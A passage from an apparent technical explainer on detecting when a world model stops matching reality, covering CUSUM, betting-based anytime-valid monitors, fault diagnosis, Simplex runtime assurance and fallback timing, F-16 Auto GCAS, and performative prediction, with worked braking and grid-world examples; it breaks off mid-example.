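Roughly, a monitor that raises a false alarm only once in γ readings needs evidence with odds of about γ to one before it raises an alarm, or log odds of ln γ. Each reading after the change adds D to the log odds on average, so detection takes about ln γ / D readings. For the worn tyres and a γ of 10,000, that is 9.2 / 0.5, or about 18 readings.

Lorden's worst case covers both the time of the change and the readings before it. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) shows that for CUSUM the worst case is a change that arrives when W is zero, because a positive W is already closer to the threshold. Engineers can therefore estimate the worst-case delay by simulating data in which the change is present from the first reading. Lorden proved that CUSUM reaches his limit as γ grows, and others later proved that, for every γ, no test has a shorter worst-case delay.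 These results assume independent readings and known distributions before and after the change.

The next table compares CUSUM with a test that raises an alarm when any single residual exceeds a threshold. The CUSUM figures come from a standard approximation.

| False-alarm interval γ | Delay, single readings | Delay, CUSUM | ln γ / D |
|---|---|---|---|
| 930 | 52 | 10 | 14 |
| 10,000 | 305 | 15 | 18 |
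| 64,000 | about 1,300 | 19 | 22 |

In every row, CUSUM's delay is about three readings shorter than Lorden's formula gives, because the formula leaves out a constant that is negligible only when γ is very large. At practical values of γ, the formula is therefore a good guide to the delay but not a strict minimum. At ten readings a second, the middle row means one false alarm per 17 minutes of braking and a delay of 1.5 seconds. Testing each reading separately would take 30 seconds to detect the change, and a car braking from 100 km/h on the worn tyres stops in less than seven seconds.

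Multiplying the false-alarm interval γ by ten adds only about 4.6 readings to the delay. Halving the size of the shift divides D by four and roughly quadruples the delay, so very small or slowly growing changes are hard to detect quickly.

The false-alarm interval γ is only an average. The time to the first false alarm roughly follows an exponential distribution, so a monitor with a γ of 10,000 readings has about a 10% chance of a false alarm in its first 1,000 readings and a 63% chance in its first 10,000. Veeravalli and Banerjee explain that the theory uses an average time because the probability of an alarm before the change depends on when the change is likely to happen, which is usually unknown.

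If engineers do know roughly how often changes occur, they can use a test by the mathematician Albert Shiryaev, which uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that the change has already happened. Veeravalli and Banerjee simulated it for the same shift of one standard deviation, with a 1% chance of a change at each reading. When the probability of a false alarm was 0.56%, the average delay was about 14 readings. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer doubled the delay to about 28 readings.

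### When nobody knows what the change will look like

CUSUM needs f₁, the distribution after the change, but people seldom know how badly the tyres will wear. A wrong guess slows detection. If engineers tune CUSUM for a shift of one standard deviation with a γ of 10,000, it takes about 73 readings to detect a shift of half a standard deviation, compared with 49 for a test tuned to that shift. A shift of two standard deviations takes about 5.5 readings instead of 4.5. A shift of a quarter of a standard deviation takes more than 500, because the evidence is still negative on average and W keeps returning to zero. The test almost never detects a shift in the opposite direction, so engineers usually run a second, mirrored CUSUM, which roughly halves the combined false-alarm interval.

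Xie and colleagues describe two general remedies, the first of which is the generalised likelihood ratio test. It tries every possible size of shift and keeps the one that best fits the recent residuals. For a bell curve, if the last m residuals have an average of a, the evidence for the best-fitting shift is m·a²/2. If the last 20 residuals average 0.8, the evidence is 6.4, and if the last five average 1.4, it is 4.9. The test takes the largest value over all m, so it can detect both a long, mild shift and a short, severe one. Unlike CUSUM, it generally can't update its result from one stored number. It needs the past residuals, so practical versions use only a recent window.

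The mixture test averages the likelihood ratio over many possible shifts, with weights that the engineers choose in advance. For large γ, its delay approaches the best possible delay with practically any choice of weights. Both tests need a somewhat higher threshold than CUSUM for the same γ, because random variation is more likely to resemble one of many shifts than a single specified shift.

Engineers who don't want to specify f₁ can use a weighted average of past readings, with weights that shrink with age. If each reading counts 90% as much as the one after it, a reading from 20 steps ago counts 12% as much as the latest. This method is simple, but Lorden's optimality result doesn't apply to it.

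CUSUM also works when readings depend on each other. The program then uses the probability that the model gave to each reading based on the previous ones, instead of fixed distributions. A world model supplies these probabilities, but someone must also supply an alternative model to compare it with.

An error in f₀, the distribution before the change, causes more trouble. If the tyres are good but the real noise is 10% larger than the model predicts, the false-alarm interval drops from 10,000 readings to about 3,000. If the model's predictions are off by a tenth of a standard deviation on average, it drops to about 2,800. Nearly every learned model has errors of this size, and most of them are harmless.

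### Betting against the model

The monitors in *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* avoid this problem by testing a range of probabilities, and they need no description of the change. The paper's example is an agent that moves left or right along a line of cells. In the model, a move succeeds with a probability between 0.65 and 0.85, and otherwise the agent slips one cell the other way. In reality a wind blows to the right, so moves to the right succeed with probability 0.95 and moves to the left with probability 0.55, both outside the range.

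A betting monitor starts with an imaginary wealth of 1. Before each step, it stakes all its wealth on the outcome and sets a payoff for each result. Say the agent is about to move right, and the monitor will multiply its wealth by 1.1 if the move succeeds and by 0.4 if the agent slips. The bet is fair if its average payoff is at most 1 for every probability in the model's range. The worst case is a success probability of 0.85:

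0.85 × 1.1 + 0.15 × 0.4 = 0.995

So if the model holds, the monitor can't expect to get richer. With the wind, the average payoff is 1.065. But wealth multiplies from step to step, so what matters in the long run is the average of its logarithm:

0.95 × ln 1.1 + 0.05 × ln 0.4 ≈ 0.045

One slip cancels the gains from nearly ten successes, but with the wind, slips happen only once in 20 moves. The monitor raises an alarm when its wealth reaches 20. Since ln 20 is about 3 and the log of the wealth grows by about 0.045 per step on average, this takes about 3 / 0.045, or 67 steps, if the agent always moves right. If the real success probability were 0.85, the edge of the range, the wealth would halve about every 12 steps.

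A bet with a higher average payoff isn't always better. A bet that pays 1/0.85, or about 1.18, for a success and nothing for a slip is also fair, and with the wind its average payoff is 1.12. The wealth reaches 20 after 19 successes in a row, which happens 38% of the time. In the other 62% of runs, a slip reduces the wealth to zero first, and the monitor can never raise an alarm.

To find the best bet, the monitor takes its estimate of the real probabilities, finds the closest distribution that the model allows, and multiplies its wealth by the ratio of the two for whichever outcome occurs. If the estimated success probability is 0.95, the closest allowed value is 0.85, so a success multiplies the wealth by 0.95/0.85, or 1.12, and a slip multiplies it by 0.05/0.15, or 0.33. The wealth's logarithm then grows by 0.051 a step on average, and the alarm comes after about 59 steps. This growth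 rate is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the real distribution and the closest allowed one, so D limits a betting monitor's speed just as it limits CUSUM's. An estimate of 0.8 is already in the allowed range, so the ratio is 1 for either outcome and the monitor doesn't bet. A wind half as strong would move both success probabilities only to the edges of the range, so no fair bet could profit from it.

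### Why the chance of ever raising a false alarm is limited

Suppose the model holds, and the monitor stops betting as soon as its wealth reaches 20. Every bet has an average payoff of at most 1, and no stopping rule can make a series of such bets profitable on average. The monitor's average final wealth over many runs is therefore at most its starting wealth of 1. If a fraction p of the runs reached 20, the average would be at least 20p, so p can't exceed 1/20, however long the runs are.

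Jean Ville proved this result, now known as Ville's inequality, in 1939. If the monitor raises an alarm only when its wealth reaches 1/α, the chance that it ever raises a false alarm is at most α. This limit holds even if the real probabilities change from step to step, as long as they stay in the model's range. It also holds if someone checks the wealth after every step and uses it to decide whether to continue, a situation in which the 1.96 rule fails.

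Statisticians call the payoff of a fair bet an e-value. An e-process is a nonnegative score whose average is at most 1 whenever one chooses to stop, if the hypothesis under test is true. The wealth of a betting monitor is the simplest example. In some problems, a more general e-process can detect a false hypothesis that betting wealth can't. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* proves that this doesn't happen for models that give ranges of probabilities, like the one on the line. For any monitor that limits its chance of a false alarm to α, there is a betting monitor with the same limit that raises its alarm at least as early on every run, so a designer needs to consider only betting monitors.

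The 5% applies to each monitor separately. In a fleet of 1,000 cars, up to 50 may raise a false alarm at some point. To limit the chance of any false alarm in the whole fleet to 5%, each car needs a threshold of 20,000. In the example, this increases the delay only from 67 steps to about 220, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the threshold.

CUSUM does not limit the probability of ever raising a false alarm, because it keeps restarting from zero and each restart gives it another chance to be wrong. But restarting also keeps it ready to detect a change at any time. A betting monitor never restarts, and it loses wealth while the model holds. Suppose the wind starts only after 1,000 calm steps, in which moves to the right succeeded with probability 0.75. A monitor that used the 1.1 and 0.4 bet throughout would have multiplied its wealth by about 10⁻⁶⁸, and it would need about 3,600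 windy steps to reach 20. A monitor that stops betting when its estimate is within the range loses much less, but it still has to recover that loss after the wind starts. The basic betting monitor is therefore best at showing that a model was wrong for its environment from the start, and CUSUM is best at detecting that a good model has stopped working.

One can combine the two ideas by having a new bettor arrive at every step with a wealth of 1 and join in the same bets. The monitor raises an alarm when the bettors' total wealth reaches γ. If the model holds, their average total wealth is at most the number of bettors who have arrived. For the total to be at least γ at the alarm, at least γ bettors must have arrived on average, so the false-alarm interval is at least γ. Veeravalli and Banerjee give this argument for the Shiryaev–Roberts test, a close relative of CUSUM, and it applies to any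 series of fair bets. On the line, the bettor who arrives just as the wind starts has a full wealth of 1, however long the calm lasted. With a γ of 10,000, the alarm comes within about 206 steps of that moment on average. Like CUSUM, this monitor has a false-alarm interval, but it no longer limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm.

### What the monitor bets on

The real probabilities are unknown, so a monitor has to learn from experience how to bet. The paper compares several ways to do this on a line of 13 cells, where the agent moves left nine times out of ten. An ideal monitor, given the wind in advance, raises the alarm after about 130 steps on average, compared with 59 when the agent always moves right. It takes longer because success probabilities of 0.55 and 0.65 are harder to tell apart than 0.95 and 0.85.

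One design estimates the success probability separately for every cell and action, which makes 26 estimates even though the wind is the same everywhere. Its alarm takes about 2,100 steps to go off.

*Alignment Monitoring* (Henzinger, Kueffner and colleagues, 2025) instead scores each prediction by how well it matched the outcome, as one might score a weather forecaster, and pools the scores from all the cells. A betting monitor that bases its bets on such scores has few parameters to learn, and it raises the alarm after about 1,200 steps. But the scores depend only on the probability the model gave to the outcome, so they don't record whether the agent went left or right.

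A third design lets the bets depend on the coordinates of the cells, so the monitor can learn in every cell at once that the model gives too little probability to outcomes to the right. It is the fastest of the three.

| Design | Average steps to the alarm, with the best fixed bets | While learning which bets pay |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal monitor | 130 | (nothing to learn) |
| Coordinates | 175 | 350 |
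| Scores | 650 | 1,200 |
| Each transition separately | (not reported) | 2,100 |

The coordinate monitor learns how to bet by dividing its starting wealth equally among 300 bettors, each with a randomly chosen betting rule. The bettors with good rules soon hold most of the total. The total is always at least one three-hundredth of what the best rule alone would have earned, so at worst the monitor has to grow its wealth by an extra factor of 300. If log wealth grows by 0.045 a step, this takes about 128 more steps. Dividing the wealth doesn't affect the limit on false alarms, because an average of fair bets is itself fair.

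### A monitor that is blind however long it runs

The score-based monitor works on this line only because the agent mostly moves left. Suppose the agent instead moves left and right equally often. Moves to the right succeed 95% of the time and moves to the left 55%, so 75% of all moves succeed, which is also the middle of the model's range. Over the whole run, outcomes to which the model gives a probability of 0.75 happen 75% of the time, and those to which it gives 0.25 happen 25% of the time. A monitor that sees only those probabilities gets the same statistics as it would without wind, so it gains no evidence of the wind however long it runs.

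The model is nevertheless wrong about every move. If there is a drop at the right-hand end of the line, an agent stepping away from it fails 45% of the time, but the model predicts a failure rate of at most 35%. Opposite errors can cancel out in the overall record, as when a forecaster is too optimistic on Mondays and too pessimistic on Tuesdays but accurate over the week. To detect the problem, a monitor needs data on which action the agent took or which way it moved.

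### Results over 925 cases

The paper also tests the designs on five windy grids and 18 standard Markov chains, which model systems that move at random between states, such as communication protocols. Each of its 925 cases combines one of these environments with a model that is exact, distorted in one of nine ways, or missing the wind. Some models give single probabilities and others give ranges of probabilities. The paper simulates each case 300 times for up to 10,000 steps, with a threshold of 20.

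In the 148 cases where the model was right or its range included the truth, every monitor raised false alarms in fewer than 5% of runs. The paper compares how well the monitors detect wrong models on the 210,221 runs in which an ideal monitor raised an alarm. The paper's general-purpose monitor, which divides its wealth among 300 bettors and uses only the model's predicted probabilities, missed 5.0% of them. The score-based monitor missed 15.8%, and the one that learns each transition separately missed 21.5%. The general-purpose monitor raised its alarm before the score-based one in 35% of the runs and after it in 12%, with ties in most of the rest.

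The results differ on the windy grids, where the agents choose their directions evenly. The coordinate monitor detected the change in nearly twice as many runs as the general-purpose monitor, which misses the same changes as the scores, and in 5.6 times as many as the monitor that learns each transition separately. The coordinates helped because the designers had given the monitor the right kind of information for detecting a steady wind. The coordinate monitor would be less suited to detecting a fault in a single cell, and the monitor that learns transitions separately is competitive in small environments whose states keep recurring.

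All these environments have finitely many states, and the wrong models were wrong from the first step. The paper suggests applying the method to learned world models with discrete internal states but doesn't test this. Computation time, at least, shouldn't be an obstacle, since the slowest monitor took 6.5 milliseconds per step in the most demanding environment.

### Monitors that test something else

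Henzinger and colleagues designed their own monitor to score a model rather than accept or reject it. It reports an interval for the model's average score so far, and with high probability all the intervals it ever reports are correct. On the line, one could use the Brier score, which sums the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and what happened, so lower is better. If the model predicts a success with probability 0.75, a success scores 0.125 and a slip scores 1.125. A correct model averages 0.375. With the wind and an agent that moves left nine times out of ten, the average is 0.535, and after 1,000 steps the 95% interval runs from about 0.45 to 0.62.

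A correct model of a very noisy system can score worse than 0.535, so that average alone doesn't show that a model is bad. Henzinger and colleagues therefore offer a second monitor that compares two models on the same data, such as a new one and an older one that engineers trust. It can often identify the better model after a few hundred observations. A third version gives more weight to the transitions that matter most to a safety proof. All three monitors cover the whole record, so they are slow to reflect a recent change. If the wind started after 10,000 calm steps, the average score would still be only about 0.39 after another 1,000 windy steps.

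Conformal test martingales also use bets, but they need no world model. They test whether the data are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the observations would have been equally probable. Suppose a fleet records one number per trip, such as the average braking residual. As in conformal prediction, the monitor ranks each new trip among the earlier ones. It can then bet that high ranks will occur too often, for example by multiplying its wealth by 2(1 − p), where p is the fraction of trips with a residual at least as high as the new one's. If nothing has changed, all ranks are equally likely and the payoff averages 1. Six trips in a row with a p of 0.1 bring the wealth to 34, enough for an alarm.

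Such a monitor doesn't detect a model that has always been wrong in the same way, because that model's errors are exchangeable. It also has limited time to react to a real change, because each unusual trip joins the comparison group and makes the next one look more normal. The order of consecutive readings from one moving car matters, so the method doesn't suit them. For this reason, *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* tests the model's step-by-step predictions.

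*Anytime-Valid Runtime Monitoring of Learned Barrier Certificates* (Cao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tests only the part of the model's behaviour on which a safety proof depends. A barrier certificate is a function B that is at least 0 in every state, is at least 1 in every unsafe state, and does not increase on average from one step to the next. If B meets these conditions and starts at 0.1, the system has at most a 10% chance of ever becoming unsafe, by the same argument that limits a bettor's chance of reaching 20. When B is a neural network trained on data, the condition on its average may fail in the real world.

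The monitor bets that B will rise. After each step it multiplies its wealth by

1 + λ(Bₜ₊₁ − Bₜ)

where λ, the size of the bet, is at most 1/Bₜ so that the wealth can't become negative. It chooses λ from the recent changes in B and sets it to zero if B has lately been falling. If the certificate's condition holds, the chance of an alarm during an episode of operation is at most α. The world model may be wrong in any number of ways that leave the condition true, and the monitor rightly ignores them.

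Cao and colleagues stress that the monitor doesn't predict accidents. If B climbs steadily from 0.2 to 1, the limit on λ caps the wealth's growth at fivefold, so with a threshold of 20 the system becomes unsafe without an alarm. This is consistent with the test's purpose, because a certificate that starts at 0.2 allows a one-in-five chance of failure, and a single failure is weak evidence against it. The monitor's wealth grows more when B repeatedly rises and falls, because it can bet on the rises and not on the falls.

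Engineers can also vary the threshold over an episode. By default, Cao and colleagues use 400-step episodes and start the threshold at about 55 times its final value. This avoids alarms during brief disturbances, such as a drone's wobble after take-off, and keeps the 5% limit on false alarms. Starting with a lower threshold gives earlier warnings but weakens the limit. If the threshold starts at 7.4 and rises to 20, the chance of a false alarm may be as high as 14%. Cao and colleagues also combined their monitor with a predefined intervention on a robot policy that acts on images and instructions. They report fewer unsafe runs, with 0.43 milliseconds added per step.

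The monitor's wealth returns to 1 at the start of every episode, so its limit on false alarms covers one episode at a time, and false alarms add up over many episodes. To limit the chance of a false alarm over a whole deployment, engineers can divide that allowed chance among the episodes, giving each a smaller share than the one before. But if each share is half the previous one, the threshold doubles with every episode, and the monitor becomes steadily less sensitive.

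## Finding the cause of an alarm and falling back in time

An alarm means that predictions and outcomes don't match, and several causes can produce the same mismatch. Suppose a car brakes hard and its measured speed falls more slowly than the model predicts. The speed sensor may be wrong, a leaking brake line may have weakened the brakes, or the road may be wet. The model may also have overestimated the brakes from the start. *Towards Safe World Models* notes that a large residual doesn't identify the cause, and adds a deliberate attack as another possibility.

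Each cause needs a different remedy. The car can ignore a faulty sensor if it has another one, but a leak has to be repaired in a workshop. On a wet road, the car only has to drive more slowly until the road dries, while a wrong model has to be corrected in every car that uses it. The emergency response is often to slow down in all four cases, so a car can fall back first and look for the cause afterwards, unless the cause also affects the fallback.

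### Separating the causes

Engineers can build several residuals, each of which leaves out one source of information and so can't respond to a fault in that source. Suppose the car measures its speed over the ground with both a radar pointed at the road and a satellite receiver.

- Residual A compares the two measured speeds. It doesn't use the brake model, so it stays near zero however badly the car brakes.
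- Residual B compares the radar with the model's prediction and ignores the satellite receiver.
- Residual C compares the satellite speed with the model's prediction and ignores the radar.
- Residual D compares the measured pressure in the brake line with the pressure the controller commanded, and ignores speed altogether.

The pattern of residuals that a fault shifts is its signature.

| Cause | A | B | C | D |
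|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radar fault | shifts | shifts | – | – |
| Satellite receiver fault | shifts | – | shifts | – |
| Pressure sensor fault | – | – | – | shifts |
| Leaking brake line | – | shifts | shifts | shifts |
| Wet road | – | shifts | shifts | – |
| Model wrong from the start | – | shifts | shifts | – |

The bottom two rows are identical because in both cases the car's real motion differs from the model while every sensor works. The two cases differ in timing. If the model was always wrong, B and C have been off in every hard stop since the car was new, whereas on a wet road they shift on a particular day and later return to normal. CUSUM estimates that a change began at the last reading where its total W was zero. In the earlier table of invented residuals, that was reading 2, three readings before the tyres failed. Data from other cars also help, since a wet road affects only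 the cars that drive on it.

The table can't distinguish every cause. Worn brake pads would produce the same signature as a wet road, because the pressure is normal and the car still slows too little. Wheel-speed sensors could separate the two, since hard braking on a wet road makes the wheels turn much more slowly than the car is moving, and worn pads don't have this effect. Two simultaneous faults can also be ambiguous. On a wet road, a radar fault and a satellite receiver fault both result in shifts in A, B and C. Each residual also has its own threshold, so if a leak is too small to push D over its threshold, the signature matches a wet road and the leak goes unrepaired.

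Systems that plan with a learned model have more places where an error can start. *Towards Safe World Models* warns against automatically blaming the world model for a collision, because the error may lie in the planner's safety cost or in the component that turns plans into commands. The paper recommends that a monitor record the time, model version, sensor configuration, action, reason for intervening and result, so that someone can trace the error later.

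### Deciding whether the change matters for safety

A change can make a model less accurate without threatening the safety claim, as long as the car can still brake as hard as the claim assumes. The mild tyre wear that never triggered the set-based check was one such change.

Many learned planners have no proof with a list of assumptions to check. For these, *Towards Safe World Models* proposes a test based on decisions. Engineers take one situation and a fixed set of candidate plans, and evaluate the plans with both the original model M and a corrected model M′. They then compare the results that matter for safety, such as which plans are feasible, how the safest plans rank and how much margin each one leaves. The error is decision-critical if any of these results differ:

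DCE(M, M′) = 1 if G(M, z, A) ≠ G(M′, z, A), and 0 otherwise

Here z is the current state, A is the set of candidate plans and G is the list of safety results.

Say a car at 20 m/s can start braking either 60 or 45 metres before an obstacle. The original model predicts a deceleration of 6 m/s² and a stopping distance of 33 metres, so both plans are safe. If the corrected deceleration is 5.2 m/s², the stopping distance is 38 metres and both plans remain safe, so the error isn't critical for this choice. If it is 4.2 m/s², the stopping distance is 48 metres and the later plan ends in a collision, so the error is critical. Whether an error is critical also depends on which plans the planner considers, and if these include waiting until 35 metres, even the smaller error is critical.

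The corrected model comes from a few recent readings, so engineers should use the pessimistic end of the estimate. If the deceleration is 5.2 m/s² with a standard error of 0.3, two standard errors below is 4.6 m/s², which gives a stopping distance of 43 metres and leaves the 45-metre plan barely safe. The test also can't account for a pedestrian missing from both models, because it only compares the models with each other. A change may be harmless for one claim and harmful for another. New tyres that brake at 7 m/s² help the car avoid an obstacle ahead, but they make a rear-end collision more likely.

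*Towards Safe World Models* recommends testing the scores that raise alarms by comparing a model's uncertainty in harmless unfamiliar situations with its uncertainty just before a safety violation.

### The Simplex arrangement

Switching to a simpler controller can often protect a machine before anyone knows what caused the alarm. Engineers call this runtime assurance. Its classic form is the Simplex architecture, which was already 20 years old when *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) described it. Simplex has an advanced controller, which may be an unverified neural network, and a simple baseline controller that engineers certify in advance. A decision module, also certified in advance, selects which controller's command reaches the machine.

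The switch to a fallback controller has to come while recovery is still possible. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour, which hasn't hit anything yet but which no controller can stop from crashing. The paper therefore distinguishes the states that satisfy a safety constraint now from the smaller set of safe states, from which the machine can keep satisfying it. *Certified Control* (2021) explains that in Simplex, the designer defines a recovery region, the set of states from which the baseline controller can always regain control and stay safe.

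1. The advanced controller proposes a command.
2. The decision module calculates where that command could take the machine before the next check.
3. If the result is inside the recovery region, the command goes through.
4. If it isn't, the baseline controller takes over.

Suppose the baseline controller brakes at 5 m/s² and the decision module checks every tenth of a second. A car travelling at 20 m/s receives a command to accelerate at 2 m/s². By the next check it would be 2 metres closer to the obstacle and moving at 20.2 m/s. It would then need 40.8 metres to stop, so the module allows the command only if the obstacle is at least 42.8 metres away.

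This calculation doesn't use the learned world model, so that model's errors can't cause a collision as long as the simple braking model is right. Hobbs and colleagues stress that the guarantee holds for any advanced controller, however complex, but they add that runtime assurance doesn't remove the need for some confidence in that controller. Simplex still depends on a model being used within its domain, but that model is simple and makes only a few assumptions, which are much easier to monitor than the domain of a learned model with millions of parameters.

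Certifying the baseline controller in advance can be hard. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, prove that checks during operation can replace this step, so the fallback can also be a controller that works well but is hard to verify. In one of their case studies, neural networks prevent collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the networks occasionally produce unsafe commands. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) adopts Simplex for its runtime layer on the grounds that no testing or verification before release can guarantee that a system will encounter only the behaviour its designers anticipated.

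### The time budget

The detection delay, the time to decide and switch to the fallback, and the time the fallback's manoeuvre takes must add up to less than the time until the accident. The switch must therefore be complete while the fallback can still recover.

If a vehicle travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) takes 1.8 seconds to detect a shift and another 0.5 seconds to switch to its fallback, it travels 46 metres in those 2.3 seconds. The detection time is about what Lorden's formula gives for a shift of one standard deviation, with ten readings a second and an average of 10,000 readings between false alarms.

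| Deceleration the road allows | Distance before braking | Braking distance | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s² | 46 m | 40 m | 86 m |
| 3 m/s² | 46 m | 67 m | 113 m |

If there is an obstacle 100 metres away when the change happens, the vehicle stops 14 metres short of it on the better road but hits it at about 31 km/h on the worse road. To stop in time on the worse road, the vehicle would have to detect the change in under 1.2 seconds or drive at 18.5 m/s instead of 20. This small reduction in speed is enough because braking distance grows with the square of speed.

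The 1.8-second delay is an average. If evidence accumulates as it does in CUSUM, roughly one delay in five is longer than 2.5 seconds, and the vehicle then needs the full 100 metres even when braking at 5 m/s². A designer who plans for the average delay will be late in a sizeable minority of cases.

*Towards Safe World Models* recommends measuring detection time from when the hazard began, as dated by an independent source, to the first usable alert, and intervention time from that alert until the fallback takes effect. It also recommends that evaluations report the deadline for safe intervention, because two detectors with similar accuracy scores can differ greatly in usefulness if one raises its alarm after that deadline.

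In the example of the left turn across traffic, Ma and colleagues list several responses short of abandoning the turn, such as adjusting its timing, creeping forward for a better view or waiting. A monitor can trigger a mild response at a low threshold and reserve the fallback for a high one. Slowing by 1.5 m/s on weak evidence does little harm, and in the example it saves the vehicle.

### When the change has broken the fallback too

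The fallback also has a domain of validity, and the change that raised the alarm may have taken the system outside it. If the recovery region was computed for a deceleration of 5 m/s², the decision module lets a car travelling at 20 m/s get as close as 40 metres to an obstacle before it switches to the baseline controller. On a wet road that allows only 3 m/s², the baseline controller brakes as certified, but the car still hits the obstacle at about 46 km/h.

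As one remedy, Hobbs and colleagues suggest building a range of deviations into the fallback's model and proving the fallback safe for all of them, as Mitsch and Platzer did with sensor errors. If the range includes braking as weak as 3 m/s², the car needs 67 metres to stop from 20 m/s. With only 40 metres of clear road, it must drive no faster than 15.5 m/s, even in dry weather when it could brake harder. The proof still wouldn't cover ice, where braking is weaker than 3 m/s².

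The fallback can also fail together with the planner if both use the same camera or map. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends partially independent sources of information and tests that delay alerts, disable the monitor or make the backup controller unavailable. When they share a sensor, the diagnosis matters immediately, because a car with a faulty radar should give its fallback the speed from satellite positioning instead of the radar speed.

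Even stopping can be unsafe. Ma and colleagues describe a humanoid robot carrying a load over ground with uncertain friction. Before waiting, it may have to adjust its footing, because the load has changed its balance.

### Runtime assurance in fighter aircraft

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is an example of runtime assurance in which the unverified controller is a human pilot. In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot over Arizona lost consciousness in a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds, while a cockpit warning sounded and his instructor radioed him three times to recover. Auto GCAS then rolled the wings level and pulled up. The aircraft recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground, and at the speed of the dive it would have fallen 3,000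 feet in about three seconds.

Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes a system that combines the aircraft's position, its performance limits and a digital map of the terrain to predict whether the aircraft is about to hit the ground. If so, the system commands a roll and a 5 g pull at the last instant, which the pilot can override. Waiting that long keeps unnecessary interventions rare, and Air Combat Command, the US Air Force's fighter command, lists activating only when necessary among the design requirements. Air & Space Forces Magazine reported that a test team completed 141 flight hours and about 1,600 automatic recoveries before the system entered service.

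Lockheed Martin, which helped develop the system, credits it with saving 13 pilots and 12 F-16s since late 2014, and reports that it is on more than 600 of the US Air Force's F-16s. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance*, from the Air Force Research Laboratory, attributes 75% of F-16 fatalities to flying a working aircraft into the ground and claims that the system can prevent 98% of these accidents. Both the rescue count and the 98% figure come from the system's developers, and the rescue count doesn't measure how often the system intervened needlessly or failed to act. The individual rescues are still strong evidence that it works, since an unconscious pilot could not have pulled up.

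The system is unusually well suited to its task because the terrain is fixed and engineers know thoroughly how the F-16 flies. Few learned systems have such a stable fallback. The system still relies on GPS and the terrain database, as AFRL notes, so a wrong position or an outdated map could take it outside its own domain.

### Before the original system resumes

Once the machine is safe, somebody has to decide when the advanced controller may take over again. If the road has simply dried, the old validation applies again. If engineers have changed the model, they have to check whether the earlier safety claim still holds. *Towards Safe World Models* calls this assurance renewal. It argues that a successful adaptation isn't evidence that the system is still safe, and lists what different changes can invalidate.

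| Change | What it can invalidate |
|---|---|
| New encoder for camera images | Calibration of the internal state, including alarm thresholds |
| New prediction component | Uncertainty margins and filters that use the predictions |
| New safety cost | The ranking of plans |
| New sensor or software version | Timing limits, and with them the time budget |

Whether a claim still holds after engineers change part of the system depends on what its proof is about. A Simplex guarantee concerns the baseline controller and the recovery region, so Hobbs and colleagues note that engineers don't have to repeat the verification when they change the advanced controller. In Dalrymple and colleagues' scheme, the proof is about the world model, so a new world model needs a new proof and a new estimate of the error ε.

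Claims based on testing are harder to carry over. If a system completes n independent tests without a failure, its failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. After 300 stops without a failure, one stop in a hundred might still fail, and showing a rate below one in a thousand takes about 3,000 such stops. If an update could have changed the braking behaviour, the stops recorded before it no longer count, and frequent updates may leave too little time to collect enough new ones.

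*Towards Safe World Models* recommends a release procedure, which it presents as a synthesis and not an established standard. Engineers keep new data separate until they have checked it, set the acceptance thresholds before they see the results, and test the new version on both old scenarios and newly discovered hazards. They then run it in the background or on a small scale, with the option of returning to the previous version. Returning protects against a bad update, but it doesn't help when the previous version stopped working because the world changed. In that case, it may be safer to keep using the fallback or to narrow the conditions in which the system operates.

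The incident log should mark when the fallback was in control. Otherwise, the next round of training may treat that stretch as ordinary driving, and the model may learn that the situation was safe. Older data can also become misleading when sensors or traffic rules change. Ma and colleagues want a system to recheck such data or give it less weight, but they warn that a system that forgets too much will repeat its failures.

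The published evidence for this last stage is thin. *Towards Safe World Models*, which covers 163 works up to September 2026, found that most studies test one detector, one controller switch or one release. It found little direct evidence on automatically renewing a world model's safety case as the model is updated. It cites one experiment, by Domberg and Schildbach, that tested a learned world model's residuals as an anomaly detector, partly on physical equipment, but didn't establish that the system could then recover. None of the evaluation resources it examined combined measures of the validity of the model's internal state, its ranking of alternative plans, physical harm, timely intervention and repeated rollback. Ma and colleagues identify a gap at an earlier stage. Learned models may express danger as images or descriptions, while fallback mechanisms need computable states and limits,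 and translating reliably between the two remains an open problem.

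## When the agent itself changes the world

Some shifts, such as tyres wearing out or roads freezing, happen whatever a planner decides. When the planner's own actions cause the shift, the usual repair of fitting the model to new data also changes the planner's behaviour, which can cause another shift. An agent can cause these shifts in four ways. People may adapt to it, its search for good plans may lead it to situations where the model is wrong, it may remove a condition that the model took for granted, or its choices may limit what data is collected.

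### People adapt to the agent

In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas criticised the way governments used statistical models to choose policies. Suppose that in a country's records, each extra percentage point of inflation goes with half a point less unemployment. A government with 2% inflation and 6% unemployment might conclude that 6% inflation would cut unemployment to 4%. But the records come from years when people expected low inflation, so a firm whose prices rose took this for extra demand and hired more workers. Once everyone expects 6% inflation, workers and firms write it into their contracts and hiring returns to normal, leaving the country with 6% inflation and 6% unemployment. The relation in the records was real, but it depended on the old policy, and more data from the same years would not have revealed this. Lucas concluded that a model can compare policies only if it describes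 how people would make decisions under each one.

Machine learning researchers study this problem under the name performative prediction. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) traces the name to the philosophy of language, where a performative utterance, such as "I promise", carries out an action instead of describing one. In the paper, D(θ) is the distribution of data that results from deploying a model with parameters θ. In one example, a navigation app recommends a small road after a concert, and so many drivers follow the advice that the road becomes congested. The app's prediction turns out wrong, although nobody tried to manipulate it.

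Suppose house prices in a town would rise by an average of 10% a year if nobody published a forecast. Sellers who read a forecast ask for more, so each point in the forecast adds half a point to the actual rise. If θ is the forecast, the average rise is 10 + 0.5θ. A forecaster who starts from the old data and then retrains every year gets these results:

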